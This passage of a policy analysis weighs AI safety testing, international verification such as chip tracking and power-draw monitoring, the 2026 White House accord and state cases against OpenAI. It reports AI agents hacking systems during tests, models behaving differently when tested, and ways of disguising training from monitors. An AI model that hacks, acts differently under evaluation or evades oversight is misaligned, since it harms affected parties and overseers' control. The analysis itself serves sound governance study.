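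Lost sales can cost more. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, a six-week wait would cost $750 million. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly". Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned about the delay.

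### Who tests, and what waits for the result

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, each country builds a new generation of models every six months, and testing takes six weeks.

| Who tests | If only the release waits | If work on the next model waits too |
|---|---|---|
| Only American companies | The lead in released models falls to 4.5 months and stays there. The lead in the laboratory is still six months. | The lead shrinks by 1.5 months per generation and is gone after four, in two and a half years. |
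| Both countries | Six months | Six months, but both countries progress more slowly |
| Neither country | Six months | Six months |

The delay builds up only if each model has to pass testing before work on its successor can start. If companies only have to delay the release, engineers can develop the next model while testers examine the last one. Trump's fear is therefore justified only if American companies stop research for each test while Chinese companies do not.

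The pre-release tests that the joint call's signatories want would therefore reduce the United States' lead only a little. Safeguards against another break-in like July's would have to apply inside the laboratory, where delays can build up.

Amodei's latest proposals are of this kind, which would use up more of the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI's role in building its own successors. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, Tech Trenches reported. If all research stopped for 60 to 90 days per generation, a six-month lead would last only two or three generations. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with their older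 models during the wait.

Delaying American releases may also delay Chinese developers. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), though several of the companies deny it. A company cannot distill a model until it can use it. If half of Chinese companies' progress depended on American releases, delaying those releases by six weeks would delay the Chinese companies by about three. In *America First*, mtslive argues that American companies could therefore coordinate to slow frontier development and still keep their lead, but admits that this is speculation.

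Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. A pause that long would outlast a lead of six to nine months, so the United States could keep its lead only if China slowed down too.

### Whether a lead is decisive

In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI. The argument is plausible for technical standards and for the values that companies build into widely used models. It is more modest than Trump's claim, since a country can influence standards without winning everything.

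In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginally better AI model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. History gives his doubt some support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, a much longer lead than it has in AI, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

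The best reply is that AI models, unlike bombs, help to build their successors. Amodei wrote in September that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. When progress is that fast, a country six months ahead might gain abilities that would normally take years to develop, and use them to disable its rival's weapons or computer networks.

Trump's argument holds only if a few weeks of testing could lose the United States its lead and the country could then never regain it. In ordinary competition these conditions conflict, because if followers can catch up within months, the United States could too. Both can be true only if there is a nearby threshold beyond which even a small lead becomes permanent. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. If it does, companies would be crossing it with models that improve too quickly for people to check,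 so the case for caution would be strongest when a delay could lose the lead permanently.

### Whether rules stifle growth

Economists have good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) estimates that French labour rules for companies with 50 or more employees reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%, partly because companies near the threshold had less reason to grow.

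Requiring companies to prove a product before selling it can slow innovation more than other safeguards do. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, and the American drug industry went on to lead the world. But the study suggests that Bengio's licences, which would also require proof in advance, could slow the release of new AI systems.

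Europe's experience with data protection also supports Trump. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU then fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and launches of new ones fell by half.

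The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including very small ones, while rules for frontier models would apply to perhaps a dozen developers, most of them rich. A badly chosen threshold could still discourage a growing company from crossing it, as in France, but a start-up making an ordinary app would have no frontier model to test.

Europe was also weak in AI before it had an AI law. The law's duties on developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, long after American companies had taken the lead. A month later, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, blamed Europe's wider lag in technology on a fragmented market and too little risk capital as well as regulation. The Commission, which had drafted the AI Act, proposed in November 2025 to postpone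 its rules for high-risk uses, evidently because it thought some of the burden was too heavy or came too early.

China's experience suggests that not all rules make a country lose the AI race. Since August 2023, its developers have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many AI services to the public, yet Chinese companies stayed within months of the leaders. The officials care mostly about political content, so these are not the tests that the joint call's signatories want.

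### What an accident would cost

Accidents can also end a lead. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX into service to compete with a new Airbus. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded it in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. In 2018, Boeing had delivered 806 aircraft and Airbus 800. In 2019, Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863.

AI companies have had only mild versions of this so far. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After a disaster like that in the United States, Congress might well stop frontier development for a year, while Chinese companies could continue.

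A safeguard that delays research by *d* months protects the lead on balance if it reduces the chance of an *h*-month halt by more than *d* ÷ *h*. A six-week delay, for example, must reduce the chance of a one-year halt by more than 12.5 percentage points. That is a large reduction for a single test to achieve, so the risk of a halt does not justify every delay. Tests that delay only the release can be justified by a much smaller reduction, because they take almost no time away from the laboratory's research.

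Theft is another risk to the lead, and it was one of the reasons for Anthropic's delay. Anyone who copied the weights of the best American model would catch up at once, without needing the chips to train it. A six-week delay to prevent that would, on average, save more time than it used if it reduced the chance of losing a six-month lead by more than 25 percentage points. Improving security while research continues would cause less delay, and even someone who cares only about beating China has reason to want that safeguard.

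## Whether an international body could set and check rules

The joint call proposes an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross capability thresholds. Anews reported that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation* reported that Guterres made the same comparison in 2023 and said only member states could create such an agency.

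A group of willing countries could agree on standards within months. Checking compliance is much harder, because inspectors would need access to data centres that are mostly in the United States and China.

### Setting standards without inspectors

An international body could set AI standards and check how countries enforce them without inspecting any company itself. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposes such a body in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs essay. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 with a paragraph in a summit declaration instead of a treaty. The FATF assesses whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering, and publicly lists the countries that fail. Banks often stop doing business in listed countries, because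 a bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

An AI version could ask governments to require outside safety evaluations and to closely supervise AI's work on its own successors. Members would trade chips, cloud computing and advanced models only with countries that met the standards. Laws are public, so it would be easy to see which governments had adopted the rules.

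It would be harder to check whether companies obeyed the rules. The FATF also had American support from the start, and banks fear its lists largely because they need dollars. An AI body that began without American support could not make as strong a threat.

Standards also depend on reliable tests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that testing before release had become less reliable, according to IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise*. A new body might therefore do better to start with the narrower job of containment and incident reports. On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for a body that would set standards for isolating models during tests and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

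### How nuclear inspectors count

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors compare the operator's books with what they find, weigh and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. For each site they calculate:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

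Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. This accounting works because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, hard to make, impossible to copy and easy to recognise by their radiation.

Nuclear inspections can miss material that a country never declared. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were checking its declared stocks. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to more places, including undeclared ones.

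The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given 14 years' warning but could not prevent the test.

The comparison with AI is weakest on who has to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections, and they voluntarily open only some civilian sites. Two of the five, the United States and China, lead in AI, so an AI agency would need the most access in countries that can largely keep IAEA inspectors out.

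### Where software differs

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them leaves the original intact, so inspectors could not detect a copy by checking whether anything was missing. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained. Barnett adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few can run it afterwards. Stopping a model from being trained is therefore much easier than controlling it later.

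Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told RIA Novosti in July that he opposed global control of AI. He preferred setting some common criteria and working with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees. He pointed to the complexity of the systems and the number of developers, Al Watan reported. This is a strong objection to having an agency track every model, but a weaker one to having it track chips.

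For inspectors, chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But chips leave no radioactive traces that would help inspectors find them, and the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to find the chips and check what they were being used for.

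### Finding the chips

Public information already accounts for most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. The same research group had located the data centres for only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres.

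Satellites can find big sites by their cooling equipment. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, with chips measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

| Chips at the site | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
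| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried hard to hide them.

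New chips are easier to track. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement to register every chip as it left the factory would gradually make it harder to equip a secret site, but it would not help find chips already hidden.

### Checking what the chips do

During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. When the operator wasn't hiding training runs, the meter detected at least 96% of them, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected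 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, that disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

These results are encouraging, but the power data was simulated because operators don't share measurements of whole data centres. Legitimate work with a similar pattern of power use also triggers the alarm.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same authors, calculated that in the worst case the readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's stated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The amount fell to about 6% under the strictest conditions considered, in which inspectors could also re-run the declared work.

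A sensor on each chip gives more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one chip while it did permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of tests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on one alarm, but any large system would need a way to dismiss most false alarms. The method can also fail without warning if the operator tampers with the first recording.

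Inspectors could fill some of the gaps by counting chips, checking seals and comparing the company's records with the meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of six layers of verification, adds whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Large-scale secret training would need many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. As a last resort, inspectors could monitor a site after its power was switched off, but its owner would lose all legitimate use of it.

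Independent evaluators could report what a model does in tests, which a power meter cannot measure. But they can test only models they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing threshold law had an independent technical way to check the amount of computing a company reports.

Better access also exposes more secrets, because a detailed record of chip use could reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls a similar dispute in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only very large training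 runs in declared data centres.

### A computing threshold in numbers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The Act's testing and reporting duties then apply. One way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time.

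Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 30 times the EU threshold, which this cluster would pass on its third day. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a much smaller project, uses the EU's formula to calculate 4.6 × 10²³ operations for its larger model, under 5% of the threshold.

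The example also shows which violations inspectors could expect to catch. A site with 100,000 chips would use about 100 megawatts and be very hard to hide. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips. That site would need about 25 years to match the run, but it could exceed the EU threshold in less than ten months.

That smaller site becomes more dangerous over time as training requires less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 10²⁵ in a little over three years at the slowest rate, or in about ten months at the fastest. A developer could then train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

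Regulators can change the threshold, but there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Experts have advised the EU to raise it to 10²⁶ to keep the law focused on the largest models. To keep covering models with the same abilities every year, regulators would have to lower it, which would bring in smaller companies and sites that are harder to find. A training threshold also misses improvements made after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing threshold laws do not cover the computing used to run a model, although giving a model more time to work on a problem can make it more capable.

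### Convening states when a model crosses a threshold

A capability threshold would not age in this way, because it is defined by what a model can do. States might agree to meet when a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. But evaluators can measure that only once the model exists, and the result depends on how they test it. A model that fails with basic software may succeed a month later with better tools or more time. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

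Compute and capability thresholds work better together. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can estimate compute before training starts. The results of capability tests could then determine whether states need to meet.

Before a model passed the tests, governments would have to agree on what the tests are and who declares the result. Otherwise the country whose company built the model could delay the meeting by disputing the evidence. The signatories of the joint call have not settled either question, or what a meeting could decide.

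A meeting might be useful even if it could not stop anything. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. War on the Rocks argues that Washington and Beijing could plausibly exchange similar warnings about AI if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that does expect this has little reason to warn its rival.

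### What others could do without the United States and China

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that, at a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. That is true of a pause, because most of the computing power is in the United States and China, but other countries have some ways to influence how AI is developed.

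One is access to their customers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members jointly restrict their markets to models that have passed mandatory tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This could work well as long as companies consider the sales worth the tests. But the customers also depend on the models. In June the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Washington could use a similar order to respond to market rules it disliked.

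Shared evaluation carries less risk of retaliation. Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN has no technical staff who can examine an AI company's work. British and American government institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. A joint institute could give small countries test results they could trust, if companies gave its staff access.

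Restricting chip supply is the strongest way to enforce the standards and the hardest to use. Trager notes that the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines from countries that fail the standards, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. Of these five, only the Netherlands and Germany signed the joint call at its launch. They would be very unlikely to cut off American companies, because their armed forces rely on the United States and the machines contain American technology. China already faces such restrictions and has responded by building up its own industry. Its chipmaker SMIC produced advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter controls, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

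Some treaties have succeeded without every major power. France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, though it had the two superpowers from the start. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but its navy follows most of the navigation rules, which suit it. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons or given up a warhead because of it. Countries outside a treaty tend to follow the rules they find useful, which is a reason to begin with incident reports and common test methods instead of limits on training AI models.

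Trager expects the United States and China to join a standards body if their trading partners do. That may be optimistic, but American companies would have a reason to lobby for joining if one certificate replaced many national tests. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center said in GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that middle powers are more likely to succeed on narrower issues.

### Sovereignty and the UN's limited power

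Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" is strong against an agency that could overrule governments, but the IAEA cannot, and states agree to its inspections by treaty. Since ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the United States has let international inspectors into private American chemical plants. The Senate set conditions to protect company secrets, including a ban on sending samples abroad for analysis. An AI agreement could similarly require inspectors to examine sensitive records on site and take away only the result.

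A government that distrusts China has reason to want verification, because without it China could break a shared rule undetected. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States extend its lead over China and develop technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. Developing this technology would not commit the United States to any treaty.

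Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, said that AI might give the UN one of its most meaningful roles but that the UN's power is limited, Boston 25 News reported. He is right about enforcement. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. But an inspection agency mainly supplies information, and governments decide what to do with it. A UN body could tell them, for example, that a company had hidden an incident or that a data centre's records did not match its power use.

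The signatories could begin testing much of this on their own territory without a Security Council vote. If they invited foreign inspectors into data centres there, with the operators' consent, researchers could try out power meters on real facilities instead of in simulations.

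## Whether promises, prosecutions and US–China talks are enough

Instead of an international body, Trump's government relied on voluntary promises from AI companies, prosecution under existing law and direct talks with China. None of these needs a treaty, and all were under way by December 2026.

### The accord of 29 September

The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a short document with Trump called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four "layers of controls and audits":

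- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

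Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that the clause on hacking came after three of the six signatories disclosed such incidents. Because the controls apply during training as well as after release, they would cover tests like OpenAI's in July. In this respect the accord goes further than the joint call, whose signatories focused on testing before release.

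Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it with a constitution. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of principles the companies had chosen to follow. Johnson's description is the accurate one, since the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch. Neither company signed.

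A voluntary promise can still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat the statement as deception. The FTC would have much weaker grounds to act if the company openly dropped the promise.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the promised steps were not new. OpenAI, for example, had had a board safety committee that could delay a release since 2024. The committee did not prevent the July break-in, which began in a test. Directors who read reports every few months cannot stop an attack that lasts a few days, though they could insist on better monitoring beforehand.

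On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, administration officials met the six companies to set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. In December it was therefore too early to judge whether they had complied. The order of the deadlines is odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Each company will also write those standards itself.

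### Who chooses the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers found that these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, they then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

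The six companies could set up a common fund like this without waiting for a law, but removing the payment would not solve everything. METR took no money for its investigation at OpenAI but still worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, which AI auditors do not yet have.

### How companies kept earlier promises

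AI companies had made similar promises to President Joe Biden in July 2023, including to test their models internally and externally and to develop ways of detecting AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a 2024 review that found progress on testing and cybersecurity, but also found that companies had more to do on publicly reporting what their models could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would.

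Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the same companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with good security may prefer not to describe it, so these security scores probably understate what companies did. But without audits, outsiders cannot tell a company that quietly keeps its promises from one that ignores them.

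Competition makes the most demanding promises the hardest to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would help nobody while its rivals carried on. Nine months later it postponed a training run anyway, so a company may still hold back without having promised to. Outside audits are a small enough burden that the six companies may well go through with them. It will be harder for the companies to act on an audit when it finds a problem that would take months to fix.

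Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. This is a fair argument for flexible methods while nobody knows which controls work best, but a law could allow such methods and still require an audit.

### What the Justice Department had done

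At the UN, Trump said his government had already used the Justice Department "very powerfully" on AI. "Everything worked out very well and very quickly," he added, according to RedState's transcript. He did not say which case he meant. Rozen and Slattery (2026) reported in *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* that he also promised to "watch it closely" through the department.

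Trump was most likely thinking of Anthropic. Eight days earlier he had written that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Associated Press linked that remark to the Pentagon's security label and the temporary ban on one of Anthropic's models. The ban was short, which fits the phrase "very quickly". But neither measure was a prosecution, and the Justice Department probably acted as the government's lawyer.

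Trump could also have meant the department's cases against people who steal AI technology. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. That month the department also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Trump is unlikely to have meant a public case about AI agents that hack, because on 1 October Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* described a new FTC inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers as the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. So whatever he meant, it was not evidence that the Justice Department could protect the public from a developer's mistakes.

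The department has since prepared to do more. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases, and he announced it on 5 November. His memorandum covers misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The July break-in does not fit this list well, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

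ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that Stephen Weiss, who helps lead the task force, said it would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. That is closer to the problem in July. But the new task force has also absorbed the staff and open matters of an earlier one that challenged state laws, and part of its job is to promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

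### The states' cases against OpenAI

State officials from both parties are seeking information from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice announced a formal demand for information around 1 October (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models, both during testing and after release. Iowa's Republican attorney general leads 15 states, including Texas and Alabama, that are also seeking information from the company.

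Delaware served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Its Justice Department had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving California information and had strengthened its safeguards since July (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

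On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability matters because a company can be negligent without intending harm, but usually only if a reasonable company would have seen the harm coming. The fact that no human directed the agents would therefore be a good defence against a criminal charge but a weak one against a negligence claim.

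OpenAI could reply that nothing like the attack had happened before, but California could point to the related activity in OpenAI's training and tests since May, which the Scientific Panel described in its brief. No court has decided the question yet.

These cases test Trump's own policy. His former AI czar, David Sacks, said on 16 September that developers could be liable if their products cause problems and that new federal rules were unnecessary, according to Reuters' *Trump says he will create 'AI Force', name AI czar*. But in 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. States can still sue under general laws, such as those on negligence, but without a specific law they have to argue in each case what a careful developer should have done.

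### What liability can deter

A developer that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the payments it can expect to avoid:

expected saving = cut in the chance of harm × chance of having to pay × amount payable

When the company has to pay, it pays for the full damage or as much as it can, whichever is less. Suppose that a precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, and that the company would have to pay in half of all cases. If the accident would cause $5 billion in damage, the precaution saves the company $50 million on average, so the company would be willing to spend $20 million on it.

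Now suppose the accident would cause $500 billion in damage but the company can pay only $50 billion. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the public and $500 million to the company. If it costs $2 billion, the company will not take it, even though it is worth five times that to the public.

The threat of lawsuits should therefore work fairly well against accidents like the July break-in, as long as victims can trace them to a developer. It works badly against the largest disasters, which are the main concern of people who want common safeguards. Lawsuits can also help by exposing internal documents. Minnesota's case against the tobacco companies, which ended in 1998, made millions of pages of their records public.

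Courts can also sometimes act before harm occurs. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If granted, the injunction would impose a condition rather like one of Bengio's licences, without a treaty or a new law. But it would apply only to OpenAI, and the judge would have to rely on experts to decide what oversight was adequate.

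AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, argued that existing laws with heavy penalties would work faster than a treaty. The EU already has such a law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in late September. At that rate, a fine could reach about $2 billion. California's 2025 law on frontier developers caps fines at $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

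AlgorithmWatch is right about speed, because these laws are already in force. If a company skips a required evaluation, the Commission can also fine it before any accident happens, while it is still able to pay. This avoids the main weakness of liability after harm. But the Commission cannot fine a developer that sells nothing in Europe, which leaves gaps that only other governments can fill.

### From New York to Shenzhen

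American courts and White House promises have little power over developers in China. In late September the Chinese company Moonshot was investigating its own safeguards after security researchers got two of its Kimi models to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons, Știrile ProTV reported. Beijing is much better placed than Washington to make Moonshot fix such a problem, which is a good reason for the two governments to talk.

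| Date | Step | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to discuss AI security with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York | An unnamed source told Reuters the day before |
| 22 September | The two countries were considering a communication channel on AI | News reports before the summit |
| 24 September and after | The countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents | The US government announced it |
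| November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Trump said so, without details |
| November, Shenzhen | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |

The entry for 22 September comes from tv3.lt's *Donaldas Trumpas sugalvojo naują pavadinimą dirbtiniam intelektui*. Axios reported the September agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and Catherine Thorbecke described the Shenzhen talks in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's claim about human involvement in military decisions was also made only orally.

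The firmest results are therefore two arrangements for talks. Nothing in the table commits either country to test a model or to report a particular kind of incident. China's phrase about human control repeats a principle that Xi stated at the White House in September, when he called it a responsibility of both countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

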